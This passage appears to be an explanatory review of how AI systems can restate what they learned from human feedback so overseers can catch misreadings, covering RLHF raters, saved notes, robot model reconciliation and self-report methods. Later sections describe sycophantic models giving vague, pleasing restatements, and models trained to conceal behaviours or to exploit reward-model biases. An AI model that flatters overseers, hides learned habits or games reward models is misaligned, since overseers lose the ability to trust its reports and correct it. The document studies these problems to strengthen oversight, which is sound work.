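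Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let U be a payoff that person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. Then

U(teacher, plain robot) ≥ U(walker, plain robot) ≥ U(walker, teacher-expecting robot)

where the plain robot assumes that people are simply acting. The first step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the plain robot as someone who isn't teaching. The second holds because the plain robot is, by definition, the best possible response to a walker. In data from 60 people, the plain robot did slightly better even with participants who knew that a learner would watch them, though that difference was not significant. An AI that took the overseer for a careful teacher might similarly conclude that every long answer without a thumbs-down was fine, when the overseer had simply not bothered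 to click.

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The best reply is that a restatement doesn't depend on the click having been a message, because the AI is asking for one now. The overseer can answer "Shall I put the instructions first?" even if the clicks were an outburst. They may even work out what they want while answering, as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) expects users to do in a guided dialogue about their values. This supports the comparison for saved notes, since the AI can write the answer into the note. It helps much less with trained weights, because training has used the click itself, and the overseer's later explanation doesn't change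 the weights unless it also becomes training data.

### Pooled ratings have no single speaker

Suppose three of the many raters whose ratings train a reward model mark down the kettle answer, one for its length, one for its warnings and one for its buried instructions. If the AI restates any one of these lessons, the other two raters can truthfully say they didn't mean that.

Who could correct the restatement depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the designers are in effect the speakers and can overrule any rater. If raters supply evidence, such as whether an answer is true, the correction should come from someone who can check the facts, because nobody's intention settles the matter. If raters are a representative group with authority over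 how the system behaves, like a small legislature, no single member can correct the restatement for the group, so they would have to vote on it.

Developers seldom say which role they have in mind, but Coyne thinks their methods give some indication. A company that tests its raters against its own staff's labels is treating the raters as an extension of itself. In that case the comparison with conversation largely holds, even for trained weights, with the developer as the overseer. OpenAI could say it had never meant to reward its models' goblins. But the raters and users who supplied the judgments no longer have a say in what those judgments meant. Where raters are supposed to have authority, the comparison needs a procedure that ordinary conversation doesn't supply. The objection mostly doesn't apply to saved notes, because a note usually records what one user wants.

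### A lesson outlasts the conversation

The grounding criterion for a remark usually depends on a single purpose. Once the listener in Brennan's example has said whether she has any nails, it hardly matters if she and the speaker would disagree about whether a tack is a nail. But feedback like "Put the instructions first" applies to every answer the assistant gives, including one about relighting a gas boiler, where the overseer would probably want a warning before the first step. An overseer who says "yes" to the restatement confirms it only for the cases they thought of.

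*SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for aligning AI agents with their users, gives the example of an agent planning a trip. The agent explains that it is choosing airports by how close they are. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria and asks for confirmation again. This works well for booking one flight, but as a standing rule, the user's answer doesn't settle whether saving $100 would still justify using JFK at five in the morning with three suitcases.

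But people give one another standing instructions too, and they revisit them when needed. A new assistant whose boss says "copy me in on everything" will ask again, or use their judgment, when an email is about the boss's birthday present. An AI with a saved note can do the same and add an exception to the note when a new case calls for one. Hyk and Saisubramanian built a system that verifies new rules before they can affect its behaviour, although they assume that preferences are fairly stable and leave more complex conditional ones to future work. So the reply works for notes as long as somebody recognises when a case needs an exception.

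When feedback changes an AI's weights, the training, rather than any sentence, determines how far the lesson spreads, as it did with GPT-4.1's Spanish and capital letters. Even if the overseer and the AI agree on a perfectly worded rule, the overseer can find out which cases the AI will apply it to only by testing cases.

### An AI trained to please

A model trained on people's approval may learn to offer whatever restatement they will accept. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when a user is unhappy with what a model said, reward models trained on users' preferences favour the reply that makes the unhappiness go away. After three thumbs-downs, that reply might be "I'll be clearer from now on." The overseer would gladly accept this, though it fits all three lessons. If the overseer does object, the model can agree at once and sound as if it had understood.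 *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) similarly points out that a model that adopts its partner's wording can look as if it is grounding when it is only repeating words.

People also say "right" to please, as Herbert Clark did about his tea, but sooner or later somebody brings the wrong drink and the misunderstanding is exposed. An overseer can likewise compare what an AI says it learned with what it does next. If the AI says "I'll leave out the warnings", it should choose draft C for the bathroom wall, and the overseer can check whether it does. The overseer shouldn't accept "I'll be clearer", however pleasant it sounds, because no particular choice follows from it.

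For a saved note, the overseer can open the file instead of relying on the AI's account, which answers most of the objection. Trained weights can't be read this way, so a restatement of what they contain is only a claim, and an AI can be wrong about itself even when it isn't trying to please anyone. All four replies therefore work fairly well for saved notes, but the comparison holds for trained weights only if someone tests the restatement against behaviour and can turn a correction into training.

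### Five chances to miss an error

Even where the comparison holds, a misreading has to pass through five steps before the overseer has caught it. The table uses invented numbers to trace 100 misreadings through these steps.

| Step | Chance, given all the steps before it | Misreadings still on course to be caught |
|---|---|---|
| The restatement is faithful to what the AI learned | 0.9 | 90 |
| It covers the case that matters | 0.8 | 72 |
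| The overseer notices the error | 0.6 | 43 |
| The overseer objects | 0.9 | 39 |
| The correction takes hold | 0.8 | 31 |

None of these figures looks terrible, but

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31

so about 69 of the 100 misreadings survive. The multiplication is valid only because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. The 0.6, for example, is the chance that the overseer notices an error which the restatement actually reveals. An experiment that mixed in restatements with the error hidden would give a lower figure, and using that figure here would count the same failures twice.

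A failure at the first step can be worse than no restatement. If the AI learned "leave out warnings" but says "I'll put the instructions first", the overseer hears the lesson they intended and stops looking for a problem.

In this example, improving noticing raises the total most. Increasing it by 0.1 raises the number of misreadings caught per 100 from 31.1 to 36.3, while the same increase in any other link raises it to 35.0 at most. The gap widens with larger improvements. Overseers who noticed everything would catch 52, whereas making the restatement perfectly faithful would raise the total only to 35. If the other four links were perfect and noticing stayed the same, the total would be 60. However, the weakest link isn't always the best one to work on, since it may be weak because it is hard to improve.

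The links also affect one another. A longer restatement might cover the important case 95% of the time but be so tedious that overseers notice errors only 50% of the time. The total would then be 30.8, slightly worse than before.

Where the AI stores the lesson changes the first and last links most. Suppose an overseer reads a saved note directly, so the first figure is 1, and editing the note works 95% of the time. With the middle three figures unchanged, the overseer catches 41 misreadings in 100. If the lesson is in trained weights instead, and the first and last figures are 0.6 and 0.4, an equally attentive overseer catches 10 in 100, about a quarter as many.

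### Robots that explain and accept corrections

Some robotics researchers have tried to build the whole exchange into robots. They call it model reconciliation, where a model is someone's internal picture of the world, the task and their partner. In earlier versions, the robot explained where its picture differed from the person's, but the person could not correct the robot when it was wrong. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose allowing updates in both directions. When the two pictures differ enough to disrupt the task, a language model searches for the fact behind the disagreement, and either the person or the robot may need correcting. They outline a user study but report no results.

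Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for a robot arm on a wheelchair and describe it in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. A user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup. The system searches the robot's list of known objects, then its record of what is in the room, and explains that green mugs are on the list but none is in the record. The user can reply that the mug is right there. The robot then suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view, or adds the mug to its record.

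This is the most favourable version of the saved-note case, because the explanation comes from the same records that the robot acts on. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every missing object. But when a precondition for an action was missing, its explanation was right only 79% of the time, partly because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of odd names raised the figure to 92%. So the first link can fail even when the lesson is stored in a readable file. Besch and colleagues also limit corrections to specific facts, such as whether the microwave is open, because teaching the robot something general often takes an expert. They leave mismatched goals, which are closer to a misread preference, for future work.

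*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied preferences using a game in which 135 people each commanded three robot scouts. The scouts had to cross a dangerous map while balancing four goals, such as saving time and collecting resources. Only the player knew how much each goal mattered. The scouts proposed moves, the player accepted or rejected each one, and the scouts inferred the player's priorities from the answers. One group saw only the proposals, a second also saw a brief reason for each, and a third saw a full explanation, including the move's downsides and how the scouts currently weighed the goals.

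The scouts learned the same way in every group, so any difference had to come from how the explanations changed the players' feedback. On a scale where 1 means the scouts ranked the goals exactly right and 0 means their ranking was unrelated to the correct one, they scored about 0.2 with no explanation, 0.4 with a brief one and 0.5 with a full one. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI can get better feedback by revealing what it has inferred. But the players had an easier job than most overseers, because the experimenters gave them their priorities as numbers on the screen.

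The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant, even though players who saw full explanations clearly understood the scouts' priorities better than those who saw brief ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these players may have had too much else to think about to use the extra detail. They also suggest that the players could not act on their extra understanding, since even a player who saw exactly which goal the scouts had overrated had only two buttons, accept and reject.

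## In what form should an AI say what it has inferred?

The robot scouts could show players their priorities as numbers because they had only four goals to weigh. An AI that has drawn a lesson from three thumbs-downs has to put it into words or examples, and the form it chooses affects which mistakes an overseer can find. Suppose the household-advice assistant has wrongly learned "leave out warnings". The table shows six ways it could restate this lesson. Some use the earlier question about mould on a bathroom wall, where only draft C has no warning about bleach.

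| Form | What the overseer sees | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the feedback | "You gave a thumbs-down to my answers on the kettle, the wine stain and the tap." | A missed click, or one meant for another answer | Any mistake in interpreting the clicks |
| Paraphrasing it | "You want better-organised answers." | A gross misreading, such as taking the clicks as complaints about wrong facts | Which kind of organisation the assistant has in mind |
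| Stating a rule with its scope | "I'll leave warnings out of all household advice." | A wrong lesson, or one that applies too widely | Exceptions that nobody has thought of |
| Contrasting two readings | "Did you want fewer warnings, or shorter answers?" | A wrong choice between those two | A third reading |
| Predicting a verdict | "For the mould question, I expect you to choose draft C." | Any wrong lesson that changes the choice | Wrong lessons that lead to the same choice |
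| Showing the behaviour | A new answer about mould, with no warning in it | Faults that are visible in that answer | Why the assistant wrote it that way |

Repeating the feedback checks only that it arrived, which is of very little use when the feedback was a click. Repetition is more useful for typed comments, because the user can spot a changed detail. Someone who asked to avoid caffeine "after 2 pm" has a fair chance of noticing if the reply says "after lunch" instead.

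A paraphrase and a rule are both restricted offers, guesses that people in conversation readily correct, but a rule gives the overseer more to object to. The rule "I'll leave warnings out of all household advice" commits the assistant to answers that the overseer would obviously reject. Even the rule that the overseer intended, "put the instructions first", can have an exception that is easy to miss, such as the gas boiler.

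Showing the behaviour is the most direct form, but the overseer has to work out what caused it. A missing bleach warning could be a new policy or an oversight. If the behaviour is an action rather than a draft, the overseer may also have to repair a mistake. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people worked with a robot that either confirmed its interpretation of each request or simply acted on it. Participants found it least effortful when the robot acted without confirming and was right, but when it was wrong, they had to detect and repair the misunderstanding themselves.

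### A restatement that fits every lesson

If an assistant says "You want better-organised answers", an overseer who meant "put the instructions first" would agree. So would one who wanted shorter answers, since cutting padding is one way to organise them, and one who wanted the warnings removed, since they come before the instructions. Because all three would say yes, the assistant can't tell which of them it is dealing with. The overseer also learns nothing from the statement, just as with "I'll be clearer from now on."

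There is a standard way to measure how much a question is worth to the AI that asks it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, use it for robots that learn by showing people two movements and asking which is better:

information gained = H(before) − expected H(after)

Here H, called entropy, measures in bits how uncertain the robot is about what the person wants. If the three lessons are equally likely, H starts at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a question whose answer shows which lesson is right gains all 1.58 bits.

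| Question to the overseer | Bits gained |
|---|---|
| "You want better-organised answers?" | 0 |
| "Shorter answers, or instructions first?", with no other option | 0.67 |
| The same question, with "neither" allowed | 1.58 |
| "Which of drafts A, B and C is best for the mould question?" | 1.58 |

The forced choice does badly because someone who objected to the warnings has to pick at random. Allowing "neither" fixes this in the example, but only because there are three possible lessons. A real overseer may have meant something the assistant hasn't considered, and "neither" won't show what it was. Drafts also help because the overseer only has to recognise the better answer, not describe the complaint.

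These figures also hold only if overseers always choose the draft that matches what they meant. If they chose each of the two wrong drafts 5% of the time, the mould question would yield about 1.0 bits. The case also has to be well chosen, because an easy question with a one-line answer yields no information. A choice among three drafts can sort the possible lessons into at most three groups, so nine lessons need at least two such questions and 27 need at least three.

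The mould question becomes a check on the AI if the assistant first records its predicted verdict, its forecast of how the overseer would judge a new case. If an assistant that learned "leave out warnings" records draft C and the overseer chooses draft A, the mismatch shows that the assistant misread the feedback. The overseer only has to make an ordinary choice, without having to spot an error. This works best if they choose before seeing the prediction, because otherwise they may go along with it.

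A correct prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that is too narrow can also produce it. An assistant that had learned "put the instructions first when the question is about cleaning" would also predict draft A, but it would still bury the instructions when the next person asks about a dripping tap. Testing it on one more case that isn't about cleaning would expose that error.

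### What a question gives away

A question that teaches an AI a lot can mislead the overseer about what the AI already knows. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey imagine a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high above the table to carry them. Its most informative question is a choice between a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and so fails to stack them. From the answer, the robot learns how high to carry the dishes, but to the person watching, it seems not to know whether to stack them.

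At the other extreme, the robot could show two movements that both end with the dishes neatly stacked, one starting low and rising, the other starting high and coming down. The person can now see what the robot knows and what it doesn't. Their answer is useless, though, because both movements have the same average height. The researchers' solution is to choose the question that maximises

information gained + λ × b

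where b is how strongly the person would believe the truth about what the robot has learned, and λ sets how much weight that gets. In the dishes example, both movements would end with the dishes stacked, but one would stay low throughout and the other would start high.

To calculate b, the robot needs a model of how people interpret its questions. The model assumes that people expect the options to resemble what the robot would do on its own. If stacking is the same in every option and height varies, they should conclude that the robot has settled on stacking and is unsure about height. The model also assumes that people remember only the last few questions. As the robot learns, it gains less from each new answer, so the first term shrinks and its later questions increasingly serve to show the person what it has learned.

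People did interpret questions roughly this way. In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen purely to be revealing and correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about. In simulations, purely informative questions revealed no more about the robot's learning than random questions did.

The most relevant test for an overseer involved ten people and a robot sorting cups onto shelves. The robot had to learn three preferences: which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to place the cup at the front or the back. The researchers had secretly made it impossible for the robot to learn the first. After twelve purely informative questions, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned each preference, including the two it had learned. After twelve questions of the combined kind, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position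 but not the cup.

In a second task, the same participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never became confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With combined questions, they stopped after about six.

The cup test shows that people can spot something an AI hasn't learned. The same principle should help them spot a misreading, which is something the AI has learned wrongly. If the household assistant has settled on "leave out warnings" and is unsure only about length, it could reveal this by offering a long draft and a short one, both without the warning about bleach. An alert overseer would see that something is missing from both. The assistant would learn more about what the overseer wants by offering drafts A, B and C, but because these differ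 in every respect, they give the impression that it has no settled view on warnings. It could both learn what the overseer wants and reveal its own view by asking the overseer to choose among the three drafts, then saying it had expected the overseer to pick C.

### Naming the uncertainty

A later review by Habibian and colleagues calls this kind of communication implicit, because people have to infer from the robot's behaviour what it has learned. Explicit communication uses a signal designed for the purpose, such as a sentence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested the two against each other. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, is for robots that learn from demonstrations, such as a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The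 distance may vary because they don't care about the laptop, or because they care but had too much else to think about.

The robot describes each movement by four features: its distance from the laptop, its distance from a nearby person, how close it stays to the table, and how upright it keeps the cup. The method assumes that the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + β₄θ₄φ₄(τ))

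For each feature, φ is the movement's value on it, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. Earlier models used one β for all features, which amounts to assuming people attend to every feature equally well.

Demonstrations alone cannot separate indifference from inattention because the two weights appear in the formula only as a product. That product is 0 if the person doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0), and also if they care but paid no attention to it (β = 0). Any given demonstration is equally likely under both explanations, so collecting more of the same kind doesn't help.

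The robot can still find out which features are in doubt. A person who attends to a feature keeps it about the same across demonstrations. The amount of variation to expect differs between features, so the robot first simulates demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each group. It then compares every possible set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. Before this step, a language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.

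High variation doesn't show whether the person didn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. For example, it might say that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop. It then learns from both batches together. In the first batch, it gives distance to the laptop a low β and the other features a high one, and in the second it reverses these weights, so that each batch counts mainly for the features the person was presumably paying attention to.

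Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the movements the robot would choose. On their scale, an improvement of 1 means going from the worst movement to the best.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
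| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only the explanation helped, by about 2% of the range. Participants who watched the robot often misidentified its problem. Even so, five of the 12 liked watching best, and another five preferred the explanation.

The explanation did not clearly produce better demonstrations. When the researchers switched off the reweighting, the result for the explanation condition fell to −0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the reweighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the robot seems to have gained mainly from knowing what participants were attending to in the new demonstrations, which it would have had to guess in the other two conditions. An overseer's next feedback may likewise be easier to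 interpret if the AI has just said what it is unsure of, even when the overseer finds nothing to correct.

The study had only twelve participants. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study can't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one. The experimenters also told participants to care about all four features, so nobody was really indifferent to the laptop, and the study didn't test whether the method can tell indifference from inattention in real people.

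Naming a feature also doesn't specify what to do about it. Some participants took the sentence about the laptop as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions, while others kept as far away as they could. If the household assistant said "I'm not sure how to handle warnings", one overseer might praise a draft with fewer warnings and another a draft with more prominent ones. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the intended behaviour, or first asking whether the feature matters at all.

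### Preferences written as rules

A rule can specify which option the user prefers, as well as what the preference is about. CLIPR, which Hyk and Saisubramanian built to turn conversations into numbered rules, starts from a set of example requests, such as asking for a drink to go with a sandwich. A language model looks for differences between the possible responses that the user hasn't yet mentioned, such as whether the drink is hot or cold. It asks the user about these and writes the answers as instructions like "Always serve drinks cold".

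In a study with 30 people, 96.7% agreed or strongly agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. Yet when the system applied the rules to 55 kitchen decisions, it chose the right option in only 84.0% of cases that resembled its examples and 87.3% of cases that didn't.

Some of the rules may have been incomplete, which is easy to overlook when everything on the list is true. The language model may also have misapplied good rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that the same rules could give noticeably different accuracy when a different model used them, so agreeing on a rule's wording doesn't guarantee agreeing on what it implies. In simulated tests on where to put household objects, which involved a much larger range of preferences, accuracy was only 47.8%, although eight other methods did worse.

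Rules still seem a good format. A competing system that also questioned users, but kept the transcript instead of writing rules, chose correctly in 69.5% of the cases that resembled the examples.

CLIPR also checks its rules against the user's verdicts. After each decision, the user accepts it or names the option they would have preferred. Each decision is therefore a kind of predicted verdict, though the user sees it only after the system has acted. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, the system asks another question and drafts new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions the user has judged.

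That test protects a working set of rules from one confusing answer, but it cannot distinguish between lessons that fit all the old cases equally well. "Leave out warnings" would pass because it explains all three thumbs-downs. When the researchers had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, the test still accepted 8 of the 33 resulting revisions.

An automatic critic can also reject weak hypotheses before an overseer sees them. PREFINE, a system presented in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026), infers preferences from what a user has booked or ordered and stores them as short text. After each session, a language model proposes a hypothesis. The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the hypothesis has enough support in everything the user has done so far, is general enough to reuse, would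 guide a decision, and holds over time. If the hypothesis fails, the model revises it and tries again, up to five times.

In one example, a user who has chosen cheap restaurants and free attractions now rents a compact car. The system proposes "prefers compact cars". The verifier rejects this because it rests on a single session and only restates the choice. It accepts the system's next attempt, "prefers budget-friendly options". When the user later asks for a flight, the system books economy, although it has no record of the user flying before.

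Yoon and colleagues examined 575 rejected hypotheses, a tenth of the total, and found that 64.4% had too little evidence or were too specific. When requests gave no other clue to the missing details, the system's unchecked first guesses scored 21.5 out of 100. Revising those guesses five times without the verifier lowered the score to 13.4, while revising them with it raised the score to 57.9.

Even so, 79 of the 459 final hypotheses, or 17.2%, contradicted the preference the researchers had labelled as correct. The verifier has only the record the hypothesis came from, so it can't detect a wrong hypothesis that fits the record. A person could, and Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and correct the text. They couldn't test this, because they had assembled their users from existing collections of dialogues.

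The verifier's bias toward general statements may also make an overseer's job harder. In another example, the system's only information about a user is that they searched for films with a rating of 6. The verifier rejects "prefers moderately rated movies" and eventually passes a claim that the user accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones. One film search is weak evidence for that claim, which is also vague enough that many people would agree to it. "Prefers budget-friendly options" is better supported but has a similar weakness. Someone who likes cheap restaurants may still want more legroom on a ten-hour flight, and is more likely to say so if the system adds, "so I'll book economy."

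## Does the AI's account match what it learned?

"I'll put the instructions first" is a good restatement to check because it commits the household assistant to something definite. But an assistant that had learned to leave out warnings could write the same sentence. How to find out what the assistant learned depends on where the lesson is stored. People can read a saved note directly, but if the lesson is in a reward model or trained weights, either the model has to report it or someone has to recover it from the training data, the model's behaviour or its internal activity.

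Even a note shows only what information the AI has, and the AI may not act on it. In a test called FACE-Eval, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions that people with different outlooks answer differently, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's outlook from a profile, emails, chat messages, browsing history or personal notes. Eleven of the models were asked only to say which side the evidence pointed to, and each got more than 80% right. Yet among the answers that counted, all of which took a stance, only 43% to 58% took the user's side, depending on how the evidence reached the model.

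Some of that gap may come from good judgment, since nobody had asked the models to agree with the user. Models probably follow plain requests, such as "Put the instructions first", more often.

### Asking the model

The obvious way to check a lesson stored in a model's weights is to ask the model. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks, without naming it. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking with some accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues summarise this work in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

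Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more detailed. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Each customer cared about five features, with random weights between −100 and +100, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. For example, a customer named Macbeth, who was buying a flat, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices per customer but not the weights.

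The researchers then had the models choose between new pairs and inferred from those choices which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights. The table gives the correlation between the stated and inferred weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
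| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models' accounts clearly contained information about themselves that the original models could not have supplied. But a correlation of 0.5 is not very reliable. If stated and real weights both follow a normal distribution around zero, a model's account gets the direction of a preference right only two times in three at a correlation of 0.5, and about 77% of the time at 0.75. At the lower correlation, an assistant would often tell its overseer that it favours warnings when it avoids them. People aren't perfect at this either, and the best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for humans is about 0.80.

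To give the models practice, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half the customers, then tested them on the other half. The practice also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may simply have taught the models to describe his tastes too. The difference matters to an overseer only if later training changes the models' behaviour but not their descriptions of it.

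### Adapters for self-description

Training a model to report its own behaviour requires knowing the right answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, knew them because they planted the behaviours themselves. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy would describe its own habit when the adapter was attached. Finally, they attached it to models with habits that were not in its training data.

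This is not quite the same as asking the model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the technique, points out that it has two equivalent descriptions. If M is the original model, δ the change that training made to its weights, and A the adapter, then

(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ

On the left, a trained model gains the ability to describe itself. On the right, a separate interpreter, M + A, receives another model's weight change and describes it.

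Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concealed behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. They also tested the adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and only two without it. But its answers never mentioned trying to score well with a reward model, which was the purpose of all 52 behaviours. An overseer could likewise get a correct list of an assistant's habits without learning what connects them.

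False reports are a bigger problem. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the same kind of adapter on seven models with hidden habits and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the habit. The success rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into English replies, but zero for one that switched to French altogether. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other habit.

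Their own method trains a new adapter for each model from that model's training data. While the model describes itself, the adapter pushes its internal activity towards the pattern that the training examples produce. Average success rose from 39% to 66%, and the share of answers describing a made-up habit fell from 59% to 29%. That share is still high, and an overseer who hears a specific and plausible falsehood may fix the wrong thing.

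An adapter built from the training data might only be summarising that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński took snapshots of a model as it learned to reply in French whenever a rare marker appeared. The reports' success rate was at most 8% for the two snapshots from before the model had properly learned the habit, and above 50% for the three from afterwards. The data was the same throughout, so the reports did depend on what the model had learned, at least for this one habit.

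All these habits were planted, while misreadings usually arise by accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied accidental changes in 213 models that people had adapted for their own purposes and shared online. They measured whether each model had become safer or riskier in 13 areas, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and tested whether the models could report these changes. The table shows how often the answers "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" were right, for models and areas that were not used to train the adapter.

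| Source of the answer | Models based on Qwen3-14B | Models based on Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 22% | 32% |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48% | 51% |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 45% | 47% |
| The researchers' adapter | 56% | 52% |

Asking the models directly did worse than guessing. Kutsyk and Zieliński suggest this may be because models asked about themselves tend to fall back on stock claims, such as being helpful and harmless. The adapter helped, but for the Gemma models it barely beat giving the same answer every time. So models can report some of what they have learned, and training improves their reports, but the evidence is weakest for unintended lessons, which overseers most need to know about.

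### Recovering the lesson without asking

An AI's account can also accurately describe something other than what the AI learned. Suppose raters preferred answers with the instructions first, the reward model trained on their choices learned to favour short answers, and the assistant trained on the reward model's scores learned to save space by dropping warnings. Accurate accounts of what the raters preferred, what the reward model favoured and what the assistant learned would all differ.

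| What someone examines | Accurate account | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' choices | "People prefer the instructions first" | Both mistakes made in training |
| The reward model's scores | "Short answers score higher" | How the assistant makes its answers short |
| The assistant's behaviour | "It leaves out warnings" | What the raters wanted |

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises the raters' choices as written principles. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups nearly identical principles, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply each of these to all the comparisons. The principles that best reproduce the choices form a "constitution". The final test is how well a language model given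 the constitution can reproduce choices that were not used to write it.

The hardest version of this test reversed people's choices, so the answer they had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of these reversed choices. Given a constitution drawn from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66%, so the principles had captured much, but not all, of the pattern.

Findeis and colleagues warn that a constitution loses information and that different constitutions can fit the same data. From the three thumbs-downs, their method could return any of the three lessons. An overseer who saw all three could pick the right one in seconds, but might not think of the other two if shown only the one the method returned.

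In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first identify how the two answers in each pair differ, then look at which one was preferred. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one from the other, and train a network to rebuild the difference from a few of 32 features. A language model names each feature from pairs where it is prominent. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

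This separates what people preferred from what the data could have shown. If both answers in every pair about kettles contain the same warnings, the votes can't show whether people prefer answers with those warnings. It can also reveal preferences that a developer might not want to teach. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

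Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. A reward model can therefore pick up a good deal that the written description leaves out. Movva and colleagues also had 5,000 comparisons with annotators' explanations of their choices. In 60.4% of them, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's roughly four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features only correlate with the choices, so they may not be what people were responding to.

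Neither method examines the model that learned from the choices. For a reward model, the natural approach is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to make the edit, with instructions to remove a named feature, preserve everything else as far as possible, and return nothing if it can't make a suitable edit. An overseer's team could remove the bleach warning from draft A and score both versions. If the score went up, the reward model might have learned to penalise warnings. But the edited draft would also be shorter, so a careful tester would replace the warning with harmless text of the same length.

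Researchers can also look inside the trained assistant. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes, simple models that read internal activity, to estimate what feedback a language model has learned to associate with its outputs. Researchers can then compare these estimates with the real feedback. If the probe's estimate for draft C were high but the overseer had marked such answers down, the assistant would have learned the wrong lesson, and somebody would still have to work out what it had learned instead.

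### What the reasoning leaves out

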